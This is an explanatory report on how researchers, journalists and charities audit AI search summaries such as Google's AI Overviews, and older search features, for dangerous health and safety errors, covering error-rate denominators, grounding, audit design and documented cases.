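# Auditing AI-generated search summaries for dangerous health and safety errors

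## What AI search summaries are and what an error rate measures

An AI search summary is an answer that a language model writes and a search engine shows on its results page, usually above the ordinary links and with links to sources. The most widely seen is Google's AI Overview, launched in the United States in May 2024. People ask search engines about doses, symptoms, poisons and alarms, and they may act on the first thing they read. Researchers, journalists and charities outside Google have tried to measure how often these summaries are wrong in ways that could hurt somebody. The error rate they find depends heavily on what they count as wrong and which total they divide by.

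### From the query to the summary

Suppose someone searches for "carbon monoxide alarm going off but no smell". (This query and all the answers to it below are invented.) Carbon monoxide has no smell, so the lack of a smell is no evidence that the air is safe. The right advice is to get everyone out into fresh air and call the emergency services.

Before generating any text, Google's software determines whether to show a summary. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a summary should add something to the ordinary results, and the company should have high confidence in its quality. Google aims to keep summaries off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics" and tries to limit them where the web holds little good material, known as a data void. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that the company does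 not publish its criteria or thresholds. Outsiders therefore cannot look up whether a carbon monoxide query counts as dangerous and can only run the query to see whether a summary appears.

If the query passes, the search engine retrieves pages from its index for more than the words the user typed. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates related queries and runs them at the same time. For a question about fixing a weedy lawn, these might include "best herbicides for lawns". For the alarm question, they might include "carbon monoxide detector false alarm causes". A page about faulty detectors answers that query well but is a poor basis for advice to someone whose alarm is sounding.

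A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then composes the text from the retrieved material. The sentences are new, so one may combine information from two pages and appear on neither. The same query, sent twice within seconds, can produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article that the Miami Herald republished in 2026.

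The links in a summary can differ from the list of pages the model read. Google's *AI features and your website* describes the models as finding more supporting pages while they generate the response. The company's 2023 patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, describes a design that links a portion of the text to a document after checking that the document verifies it. In one version, the model processes only the retrieved documents, not the query. The patent doesn't prove that Google's current system works this way, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

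### How many people see them

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's developer conference in May 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users (Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*). AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, had passed 1 billion. The two products are becoming more closely connected. Since May 19, 2026, users have been able to ask a follow-up question inside an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026). In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described "one seamless Search experience". In October, he told investors that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

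Users cannot turn AI Overviews off. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes a "Web" filter that leaves only links, but users have to select it after searching. The page also warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

Microsoft's Bing, with its Copilot answers, and the Chinese search engine Baidu have comparable features. An error rate for one product does not apply to another. This is true even of AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google says may use different models and techniques.

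### Five ways for a summary to fail

An external audit is a systematic test of a system by people who do not run it and cannot see inside it. They send queries, save what comes back and judge it. An auditor reading a summary for the alarm query might find any of these:

- A false statement, such as "if you cannot smell anything, the alarm is probably faulty".
- An omission. The summary explains correctly that old or dusty alarms can malfunction, and leaves out that carbon monoxide is odourless.
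- A missing warning. The facts about the gas are all there, but no sentence urges the user to leave the house or call for help.
- An ungrounded claim. The summary puts the life of an alarm at seven years and links to a page with nothing about how long alarms last.
- A summary where none should be. The auditor may hold that this query signals an emergency and that the page should show an emergency number and no generated text. Even a flawless summary then counts as a failure.

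Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, as another invented example shows. A person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, searches for "ibuprofen for back pain while on warfarin". The summary says that ibuprofen relieves back pain and gives the usual adult dose. Both statements are true and supported by the cited pages, but the summary leaves out that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. It might still end with "ask your pharmacist". Such advice is a safeguard cue, and it does not repair the omission, so an auditor needs to record the two separately. Google has promised to include such advice for many queries on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, its label for subjects where the quality of information is critical, and outsiders can test whether it does.

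In this report, a dangerous error is a false statement, omission or missing warning that could lead to injury, illness or delayed care if a user acts on the answer. A claim is not a dangerous error merely because it is ungrounded.

### Grounding is not truth

A summary is grounded if the pages it cites support its claims. A grounded summary can still be false. If a web page recommends running a generator indoors with the windows open, a summary that repeats the advice and links to the page is grounded, even though following the advice could be fatal. A summary can also be true but ungrounded if it cites a page that doesn't contain the information.

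Real cases are often messier. The Miami Herald article describes an AI Overview that gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. The museum opened in May 1986, and one of the three linked pages, on Wikipedia, gave both years. In another case, the AI Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to a list of inductees that included him.

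Those examples come from a study that the AI company Oumi ran at the request of the New York Times, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. In February 2026, 91% of the AI Overviews that Oumi could assess contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. Accuracy had risen from 85% in October 2025, but the share of correct answers that lacked full support had also risen, from 37% to 56%. Google had changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and whether the new model was better depends on whether one measures accuracy or support.

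### Four denominators

In a hypothetical audit of eight queries, five produce a summary, and the auditor splits those summaries into a total of 50 statements.

| Query | Searches a month | Statements in summary | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon monoxide symptoms | 50,000 | 12 | none |
| carbon monoxide alarm chirping | 20,000 | 9 | none |
| ibuprofen side effects | 15,000 | 11 | none |
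| carbon monoxide alarm going off but no smell | 1,500 | 10 | two false statements |
| ibuprofen for back pain while on warfarin | 500 | 8 | bleeding risk left out |
| carbon monoxide poisoning treatment | 6,000 | no summary | – |
| warfarin | 5,000 | no summary | – |
| ibuprofen overdose | 2,000 | no summary | – |

The rate of dangerous error is 2 in 8 (25%) per query sent and 2 in 5 (40%) per summary shown. The rate per statement is 2 in 50 (4%), which doesn't count the warfarin summary's error because that error is a missing sentence. The rate weighted by traffic is 2,000 in 100,000 searches (2%).

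The traffic-weighted rate of 2% is the one to use for estimating how many people saw a dangerous answer, while the 40% rate is more useful for deciding whether summaries on these topics should be shown at all. The traffic-weighted rate is also the most fragile of the four. If the omission were in the summary for "carbon monoxide symptoms" instead of the one for the warfarin query, this rate would rise to 51.5% and the other three would stay the same. It also assumes that everyone who entered a query saw the same text as the auditor.

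The same thing happens with real data. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and 13.7% of them brought up an AI Overview. The team's software could check 7,491 of these summaries. It split them into 98,020 claims, of which 11.0% lacked support in the cited pages. At least one unsupported claim appeared in 58.1% of the checked summaries, or about 8% of all the queries sent. All three percentages fairly describe the same dataset, but they measure whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are dangerous.

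About 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of summaries contained at least one unsupported claim, mostly because summaries averaged 13 claims each. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of 13-claim summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹³). The observed share is lower because summaries vary in length and unsupported claims tend to occur in the same summaries. In each of 205 summaries, fewer than half of the claims had support.

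Multiplying an error rate from one set of queries by the size of a different set can give a misleading total. In *Google AI Overviews*, Chandler (2026) took the 9% error rate from Oumi's questions, assumed that half of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches show a summary, and estimated 225 billion wrong summaries a year. Replacing the assumed half with the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues measured lowers the estimate to about 62 billion. That estimate is also weak, because the 9% comes from hard trivia questions and the 13.7% from trending queries, about half of them on sports, and neither set represents everything people ask Google.

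### Why average accuracy says little about danger

An accuracy rate gives every error equal weight, whether it is the wrong year for a museum or the wrong advice about an alarm. Suppose two search engines each answer 10,000 health queries. The first is right 91% of the time, and 5 of its 900 errors could injure someone. The second is right 96% of the time, and 40 of its 400 errors could injure someone. The second is more accurate overall but gives eight times as many dangerous answers.

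The scoring rule can also hide dangerous content. Oumi marked an AI Overview as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. That is reasonable for trivia, but if the rule were applied to health queries, a summary that answered correctly and added a dangerous sentence would still be marked correct.

A good overall figure for health summaries also doesn't establish that dangerous errors are rare. Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of the claims in health summaries had support, the highest share among their 19 topics, and they suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to health. This is real evidence that Google takes care in grounding health answers, but it comes from 74 summaries and measures whether claims had support, not whether they were true. If one health summary in 500 contained a dangerous error, a sample of 74 would include no such summaries about 86%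 of the time.

### What an auditor has to fix in advance

An audit's error rate applies only to the list of queries from which its sample was drawn, called the sampling frame. An auditor who keeps making up questions until one produces a wrong answer has found a real error, but can't calculate an error rate because there is no such list. Google spokesperson Ned Adriance criticized Oumi's study for its choice of queries, saying in the Miami Herald article that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the summaries would do better or worse on everyday queries.

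The auditor also has to set the standard of correctness, or ground truth, before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the result can depend on which of two conflicting medical guidelines the auditor picks. Google complained that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and preferred its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two sets. The auditor also needs a standard for grounding. Oumi checked claims against the fragment of text that each link pointed to, along with the page's title and address, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. Oumi found support for 67% of claims, and Xu and colleagues for 89%. The queries and the grading software also differed, so the amount of text checked is not the only possible cause of the gap, but checking less of each page will leave more claims without support.

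An error rate can also depend on the place, language, date, device, browser state and number of attempts used to collect the summaries. Xu and colleagues sent every query from Northern Virginia in a fresh browser with no history, and expanded each summary before saving it. When no summary appeared, Oumi repeated the search several times, which helps a test of accuracy but would inflate any estimate of how often summaries appear. Results also depend on when the cited pages are saved. In the climate category of Xu and colleagues' data, where weather forecasts dominate, the software found support for only 48% of claims. The forecast pages had often changed by the time the crawler saved them, hours or days after the summary, so the software marked temperatures as unsupported that may well have been right when Google showed them.

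## Audits of autocomplete, featured snippets and voice assistants

Researchers had been auditing search features for more than a decade before Google launched AI Overviews. They tested autocomplete suggestions, featured snippets, suicide-helpline boxes and the spoken answers of voice assistants. Many of their methods can also be used to audit AI search summaries, although the error rates they found do not apply to those summaries.

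### Autocomplete

Autocomplete in a search engine suggests ways to finish a query while the user types. It learns from logs of earlier searches, as Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*. It can therefore repeat what other users have typed, including their prejudices.

Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, typed combinations of question words and identity terms into Google, such as "why are blacks", and recorded how Google completed them. They collected 2,690 questions and sorted them by the quality each one attributed to the group. Of the 12 social groups, black people, gay people and men drew the most negative stereotypes, according to *In the press*, an account from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University. Using the same few question frames for every term makes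 the results comparable, and a health auditor can do the same with "can I take ___ with ___" and a list of drugs. The method does not measure how many people type those fragments or believe the suggestions. Baker and Potts did not argue that readers automatically absorb the stereotypes.

Google usually offers at most ten autocomplete suggestions per query. To collect more, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing autocomplete*, entered each suggestion as a new query and repeated the process with the results to build a tree. Robertson's published software includes a sample run that starts from "abortion" and goes four levels deep. It pauses for about a second between requests because search engines block faster crawlers. Within 14 minutes, it had collected queries as specific as "statistics on abortion in nigeria", along with the off-topic "cast of unplanned wedding", which apparently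 came by way of *Unplanned*, a film about abortion.

In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) started from the names of 55 German politicians and added each letter from a to z to each name, which raised the possible first-level suggestions from 10 to 270 per name. Over two days in February 2022, they collected 21,407 suggestions across eight levels, 8,899 of them unique after removing the names. To stay on topic, they cut any branch whose first query no longer contained the politician's name, such as when "volker wissing" led to "wissing", which is also a town.

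This rule removed 210 suggestions but did not catch a bigger problem. The former minister Gerd Müller shares his name with a much more famous footballer, and most suggestions for the name were about the footballer. Dropping the name removed another 610 suggestions. Someone building a list of poisoning queries would have the same trouble with "mercury" and "lead", and would have to read the output to notice.

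Haak and Schaer found that Google suggested somewhat more political terms and fewer place names for female politicians than for male ones. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045 and p = 0.022). They tested gender, party, office and age against several outcomes, and a few results like these could arise by chance. Their method builds a tree by entering each suggestion as a new query, and it is more useful for finding queries than for proving bias. An auditor could start a tree from "carbon monoxide alarm" and sample test queries from it. The wording would be close to what people type, but the tree would omit anything that Google blocks from its suggestions.

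In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) report experiments in which they varied the fragment a user had typed, the user's likely intent and the list of suggestions, and asked crowd workers for their judgments. Some suggestions were problematic on their own, and others only after a particular fragment. To take an invented example, "honey for cough" is harmless for an adult but dangerous after "3 month old baby", because honey can cause botulism in infants. A reviewer who sees only the suggestion will miss the danger, and Olteanu and colleagues warn that common labelling practices may create such blind spots. They also found problematic suggestions hard to locate, because most distinct queries are rare and people disagree about what counts as harm. AI search summaries present the same difficulties. For example, a correct adult dose can be a dangerous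 answer to a parent's question about a child.

### Featured snippets

A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows above the ordinary results as a direct answer. Snippets appear in 13% to 27% of searches, according to research that Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) cite in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*.

Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019), in *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, collected 163,412 keywords with snippets from the Polish version of Google and found that 48% of the snippets came from the page Google ranked first. Their follow-up, *Direct Answers in Google Search Results*, found that queries that trigger a snippet tend to be short and are often grammatical questions, and that Wikipedia is the most common source. Because the 2019 dataset includes only keywords that had snippets, it can't be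 used to measure how often a given wording triggers one, which would also require the queries that returned no snippet.

Answer quality also depends on the form of the question. According to Bink and colleagues' review, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found that questions starting with "where" got better answers than those starting with "who", "what" or "how". An audit made up mostly of "where" questions would therefore overstate the quality of the search engine's answers, and urgent health questions are more likely to begin with "what" or "how". An auditor can avoid this by fixing the share of each question type in advance and reporting the results for each type separately.

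*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scull (2020) found that snippets for health queries came mostly from reliable websites, such as the Mayo Clinic's. Scull also stressed the importance of warnings to consult a doctor. Even when the source is reputable, a snippet can reverse the page's meaning. In 2021, Twitter users reported a snippet that answered a search about seizures with a list of actions, including holding the person down. The source, a university health system's website, had listed them as things not to do, so an auditor who checked only the website's name would have missed the error.

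### When is a wrong answer misleading?

The most carefully designed snippet audit, *Searching for Representation* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021), was about politics. Lurie and Mulligan chose a question with an undisputed answer: which member of Congress represents a particular place. To learn how people phrase it, they paid 150 online workers $2 each to imagine a problem with a Social Security check, find their representative on Google and write down every query they used. They turned the workers' 166 queries into 26 templates, such as "PLACE STATE congressional representative", and filled them with California towns, counties and zip codes. They collected 1,803 result pages on May 3–5, 2020, and another 1,803 on May 11–13.

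The audit used the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's standard of whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. A top result was classed as "likely to mislead" only if it named a single representative from the state, and that person was either the wrong answer or one of several correct ones. Results that obviously failed to answer the question were not included. Los Angeles County, for example, contained 18 congressional districts, but many result pages showed a snippet naming only Representative Jimmy Gomez, and these were classed as likely to mislead.

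About 12% of top results were likely to mislead. In the first round, the rate was 16% for featured snippets (154 of 990) and 7% for ordinary links (57 of 813). Google gave its most prominent position to the less reliable kind of answer, although the queries behind the two kinds of result may have differed in difficulty.

In the second round, the top result had changed for 30% of the queries, but the number of misleading results was almost the same, 210 instead of 211. Someone who had reported one bad snippet and found it gone a week later could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Google had fixed the problem.

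Lurie and Mulligan also identified why the errors occurred. Wikipedia supplied 69% of the snippets in the first round and 81% in the second, and some of its articles named only one representative for a place that had several. Users contributed to the errors by typing a county or town when only a full address identifies a district. Health auditors can reuse the survey and the reasonable-user test, but they will rarely have a ground truth as clear as a district map.

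### What people do with the answer

A misleading snippet matters more if people believe it. Bink and colleagues tested this with 96 adults in the United Kingdom and four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps to prevent jet lag. Systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises clinical evidence, supplied the correct answers. Each participant saw four kinds of results page:

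- ten ordinary links
- a correct snippet above nine links
- an incorrect snippet above nine links
- a snippet contradicting the participant's own opinion, above nine links

Participants answered the question before and after seeing the page, and rated the credibility of every result. They tended to overestimate the credibility of snippets and often changed their minds after reading one, especially if they had been unsure. Correct snippets led to more accurate decisions, and incorrect snippets led to more harmful ones.

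The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot group were unsure about. The effect would presumably be smaller where people already hold a firm view. But people who search for medical advice are often unsure, so this choice distorts the results less than it may seem to.

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people medical problems to solve with Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Participants asked questions in their own words, then told the researchers what they would do. Clinicians judged the harm those actions could cause, not the accuracy of the assistants' answers.

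Participants decided on an action in only 168 of 394 tasks (43%). Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have caused some harm and 27 (16%) death. Across all attempted tasks, the rates are 12% and 7%. The researchers wrote most of the tasks around medication and emergencies, where mistakes can cause serious harm, so neither set of rates describes everyday use.

The design reveals errors that reading a transcript would miss. A user may leave an important fact out of the question, such as another medicine, and receive an answer that is correct for the question asked but not for their situation. A user may also ignore bad advice. No purely automated audit can measure either behavior. However, the 54 people produced fewer than 400 observations, which is too few to estimate the frequency of rare errors.

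### Suicide-helpline boxes across countries

In April 2010, Google began showing a helpline number above the results of some U.S. searches about suicide. It expanded the feature to 13 more countries that November, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Suicide prevention content in multiple languages on major platforms*. The helpline box is easy to audit because it is either on the page or not, so software can record it millions of times without anyone reading the results.

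Scherr, Haim and Arendt first compared countries in *Equal access to online information* (2018), using data from 2017. They replicated the study in *Algorithms without frontiers* (Scherr, Arendt and Haim, 2022), running 1,607,145 searches in March and April 2021 across 17 countries and 16 languages. They used Amazon servers in each country so that the searches came from local addresses. Each run opened a fresh browser, drew a term at random from a list, typed it slowly, scrolled through the results and recorded whether the box appeared. One list contained terms that suggested the searcher intended self-harm, another contained help-seeking terms such as "how to overcome suicide thoughts", and a third contained unrelated words, for which the box never appeared.

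These are the shares of searches that brought up the box in countries where the researchers tested several languages, from March 14 to 20, 2021:

| Country | Language | Terms suggesting self-harm | Help-seeking terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 100% | 68.3% |
| United States | Spanish | 94.0% | 25.4% |
| Canada | English | 100% | 68.9% |
| Canada | French | 99.3% | 62.0% |
| India | English | 100% | 68.4% |
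| India | Hindi | 12.9% | 0% |
| India | Telugu | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore | English | 100% | 68.9% |
| Singapore | Mandarin | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore | Malay | 0% | 0% |

In India and Singapore, Google's box worked almost perfectly for English search terms suggesting self-harm, but hardly or not at all for terms in the other languages. This difference within each country rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Google had not launched the box there. An English-only audit of Singapore would have missed the failures in the other languages.

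The replication also shows why a company's announcements need to be tested. Sweden was one of the 13 countries in Google's 2010 expansion, but the box never appeared in the Swedish searches in 2021. Elsewhere, coverage had improved a great deal since 2017. For terms suggesting self-harm, the display rate had risen by 68 percentage points in Germany and 72 in South Korea.

When Scherr and colleagues repeated their English searches from March 30 to April 5, the display rate for help-seeking terms had dropped from 68.9% to 36.7% in Canada and from 68.4% to 36.4% in India, though it was still 68.3% in the United States. They nevertheless describe display rates as very stable over time. Google may have changed the feature outside the United States, or the set-up may have differed in some way the researchers did not notice. In either case, an auditor studying Canada or India only during the first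 round would have reported a rate about twice as high as one working only during the second.

### 53% in English, 13% in Spanish

*How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries* (Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2021), another audit from March 2021, found helpline information for 53% of English queries and 13% of Spanish ones. Both figures pool results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, though *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health* (Zha and Chang, 2026) attributes them to Google.

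The sample was also small, with ten queries on three search engines, or 30 searches per language. The percentages therefore correspond to 16 searches in English and 4 in Spanish. Google showed helpline information in 11 of its 20 searches across both languages. At most four of those were in Spanish, so Google's rate was between 70% and 100% in English and no higher than 40% in Spanish. The sample does show a gap between the languages on Google, but the published percentages combine all three engines and so don't measure the size of Google's gap.

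In the same month, Scherr and colleagues found a rate of 94% for Spanish terms suggesting self-harm, also on Google in the United States. The results probably differ mainly because the studies used different queries. Borge and colleagues used several that named a method, along with some from research on what people had searched for before being hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their only query that mentioned neither suicide nor a method, "everything seems overwhelming and pointless", never brought up a helpline on any engine in either language. A list of obvious terms would have made the feature look much better than it was for people who express distress less directly.

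A literal Spanish version of that query sounded unnatural to native speakers, so the researchers used "me quedé sin esperanzas" ("I am left without hope"). If the original and Spanish queries return different results, the language, the wording or both could be the cause.

Borge and colleagues also had people read the linked pages. On Bing and DuckDuckGo, Spanish searches produced fewer helplines than English ones, but also fewer links to harmful content (by 18 and 15 percentage points, respectively). The presence of a helpline is therefore a poor measure of how safe the results page is as a whole.

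### Separating a real difference from noise

Two people who enter the same query may see different results because of their search history, their location or chance. Auditors of older search features developed several methods for telling these causes apart, and most of the methods work for any kind of result.

The simplest control for personalisation is a clean browser profile, with no history and no login. This keeps the auditor's earlier searches from affecting the results, but it doesn't show whether real users with long histories see the same thing. Haim, Arendt and Scherr (2017) tested this for suicide-related searches in *Abyss or Shelter* and found that the wording of the query affected the helpline box far more than past browsing did. In their review of earlier audits, Zha and Chang name IP address and login state as the most consistent predictors of personalisation in ordinary search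 results.

Search results can vary by chance even with a clean profile, so auditors use paired controls to measure that variation. Hannák and colleagues (2013) applied this method to Google in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. Two identical browsers send the same query at the same moment, and any difference between their results is noise. A third browser sends the same query but differs in one respect, such as having a search history. Auditors count only the difference beyond the noise as an effect.

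Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor wants to know whether AI Overviews appear for the same queries in Chicago and Dallas. Two identical browsers in Chicago send the same 200 queries, and for 12 of them (6%) only one browser shows a summary. When one browser is in Chicago and the other is in Dallas, this happens for 18 queries (9%). Without the Chicago pair, the auditor would report that location matters for 9% of queries. Subtracting the 6% difference found within Chicago lowers the estimate to 3%, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

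Auditors also need to take care with location. They can rent a server in the country being studied, as Scherr and colleagues did, or set a location in the software that sends the query, as Lurie and Mulligan did to make all their searches appear to come from Bakersfield. Hu and colleagues ran their queries on baby care and pregnancy from a New York address, then checked five locations and found no significant differences in the snippets or AI Overviews. That result supports using one location for those topics, but assuming the same would be risky for queries whose correct answer depends on location, such as the number of the nearest poison control centre.

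### What breaks when the text is new each time

Older audits took less work partly because the same content appeared repeatedly. Borge and colleagues collected 1,200 links but had only 840 distinct pages to judge. In Lurie and Mulligan's data, one snippet about Los Angeles County appeared on many result pages, so a single judgment of its content could cover all of them. A language model writes a new summary each time, so judging 1,200 AI search summaries can mean reading 1,200 different texts.

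Software can record whether an AI Overview appears, just as it recorded the helpline box. Safeguard cues are harder to detect automatically, because phrases such as "ask your pharmacist" and "a doctor should look at this today" share no keyword that a simple search would catch.

Comparing two rounds of results is also less informative for generated summaries than for copied snippets. When a copied snippet changes, either Google has chosen a different passage or someone has edited the page. Generated summaries may give the same advice even if every sentence is different, while adding a single "not" may reverse the advice. Auditors therefore have to compare the meaning of the answers. To measure noise in the content, they also need several answers from each browser, because one pair of identical browsers is no longer enough.

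AI search summaries are harder to audit than featured snippets, mainly because a summary may draw on several pages instead of one. Anyone who doubted the seizure snippet could open the link and see that the list came under a warning. A sentence that combines several pages can be wrong even if every website is reputable. Hu and colleagues found that AI Overviews and featured snippets on the same results page were inconsistent in about a third of cases, so auditors can't rely on the snippet to check the summary either. They have to read every cited page, even though the error may not be on any of them.

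## Dangerous answers found by journalists, charities and users

Users began posting screenshots of absurd AI Overviews soon after the launch in May 2024. One overview recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Fortune (2024) traced the advice, almost word for word, to a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. GZERO Media reported that another overview recommended eating one rock a day for its nutritional value.

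*AI Overviews*, a Google blog post from that month, attributed the rock answer to a data void. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious page addressed the question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it. The overview linked to that page, so the absurd answer was grounded in a source. Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and user-generated content. It said these updates covered broad sets of queries and that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. According to GZERO Media, The Verge reported that Google was also removing embarrassing answers by hand after users posted them.

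Anyone who collects such cases has to watch for fakes. Google said that many of the screenshots were fabricated, including some with dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. It also reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that brought up an AI Overview. That figure counts only what Google found and classed as a violation, so it doesn't measure the rate of dangerous errors. An answer that leaves out a warning, for example, may not violate any policy.

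### The charities and the Guardian

In early January 2026, the British newspaper the Guardian published an investigation of much more ordinary queries. Its reporters tried a range of health searches and sent the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to a Search Engine Journal news report. The published examples included some from Pancreatic Cancer UK, the British Liver Trust, the gynaecological cancer charity the Eve Appeal and the mental health charity Mind.

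The charities had been raising concerns for most of the previous year. The British Liver Trust noticed misleading answers about liver tests in early 2025. That March, 70 health organisations discussed AI Overviews at an online meeting, and in May three of them compiled the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, using examples from about a dozen. The Forum, a British membership body for people who work in health information, says in *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* that the report was presented to Google in July 2025. It already included the pancreatic cancer and liver-test answers that the Guardian published six months later, so these two cases were not independent discoveries.

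### Why the experts objected

An AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and listed them. Pancreatic Cancer UK objected that many patients need those foods to gain or maintain weight, and that patients who lose too much weight may not be well enough for treatment. In Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, Google replied that the right advice depends on the patient, that the overview went into detail about types of fatty food, and that it cited reputable sources such as Johns Hopkins University. Google is right that patients differ, but the answer is a problem for that reason, because Google doesn't know which kind of patient is searching. A list of foods to avoid may suit a patient who can't digest fat and harm one who is losing weight.

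The error in the liver example was mainly an omission. For "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the overview gave a set of numbers but didn't mention that people with advanced liver disease can have normal results. A patient who compared their results with these numbers might skip a follow-up appointment. The British Liver Trust also pointed out that about 20% of people with results outside the range have a healthy liver and may worry for nothing. According to the charity, the numbers were accurate only for adult men. Three of the overview's sources were American and one was Indian, and the charity warned that the figures could differ from British norms by a factor of up to 10.

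An overview for the search "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests" listed the Pap test, which looks for cell changes in the cervix. The Eve Appeal states that this is not a test for vaginal cancer. Someone with symptoms and a recent clear Pap result could wrongly conclude that they don't have the disease. The Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* reports that the charity got different answers, drawn from different sources, when it repeated the search.

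Mind's head of information, Stephen Buckley, told the Guardian that some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders contained "very dangerous advice". The charities' 2025 report describes similar answers. A search for "I'm being spied on" produced an overview about identifying the spy and taking the matter seriously. That is sensible advice for someone with a real stalker, but it could strengthen the delusions of someone with psychosis. Another overview recommended eating only one 500-calorie meal on some days, which could encourage a person with an eating disorder. A third gave the length of a manic episode as a week, which is the minimum for a diagnosis. Mind worried that people would put off seeking help, expecting the episode to end by itself.

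The danger in Mind's first two examples depends on who is searching. A reviewer who reads "I'm being spied on" as a question about surveillance might give the answer full marks.

### Google's replies

Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It said the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful. It later added that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate".

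The complaint about screenshots deserves the most attention from auditors. Google collapses long overviews, so a screenshot of the visible part can leave out a warning further down. But a user who doesn't expand the overview won't see the warning either. The best evidence would therefore be two screenshots, one taken before the overview is expanded and one after.

The point about sources is weaker, because a reputable source doesn't make an answer safe. The clinicians' finding also doesn't resolve the objection about liver tests, because every number in an overview can be accurate for some patients while the missing warning puts others at risk. The phrase "in many instances" doesn't specify how many examples the clinicians did find inaccurate.

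Google also argued that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets. It had made the same comparison in its 2024 blog post, citing internal tests but giving no accuracy figure for either feature. Even if the comparison is correct, it is not very reassuring, because Lurie and Mulligan found many misleading snippets.

### Two queries without an overview

On January 11, 2026, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for the liver-test query above and for the same query with "function" in place of "blood". Two days later, both queries returned short excerpts from ordinary search results instead of overviews, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Google declined to comment on individual removals.

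The Guardian also tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function test. Both still produced overviews, and Google said it was reviewing them, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the technology site TechCrunch tested the variations several hours after the Guardian's story appeared and found no overview for any of them. Google may have extended the block that day, but the difference could also come from chance or location, since neither newsroom ran repeated tests under fixed conditions.

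Google seems to have handled the Pap test differently. When a Tom's Guide reporter searched for vaginal cancer symptoms, an overview still appeared, but it now made the distinction about Pap tests. An auditor who records only whether the original sentence is gone would count a removed overview and a corrected one as the same outcome. Removing an overview also doesn't guarantee a safer page, because the excerpts that replace it may lack the same warning.

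The British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading overview. The MS Society, which supports people with multiple sclerosis, had corrected an overview in another way. It had discovered by chance that the overview treated secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as a stage that follows the primary progressive form, although they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The charity published a web page that answered the question directly, and the overview changed.

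### Disclaimers below the answer

In February 2026, the Guardian reported on the disclaimers Google puts under AI Overviews. According to MIT News, Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told the newspaper that the danger lies in "the absence of disclaimers when users are initially served medical information". Pataranutaporn argued that a disclaimer interrupts people's automatic trust and makes them read more critically. This is plausible, but the interview did not test it.

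Google says its overviews recommend seeking expert advice. Even if the full text does, someone who reads only the first few lines could miss it. Other audits have counted how often safeguard cues appear, but an auditor should also record whether each cue is visible before the user expands the overview.

### Bleach, mushrooms and a tsunami

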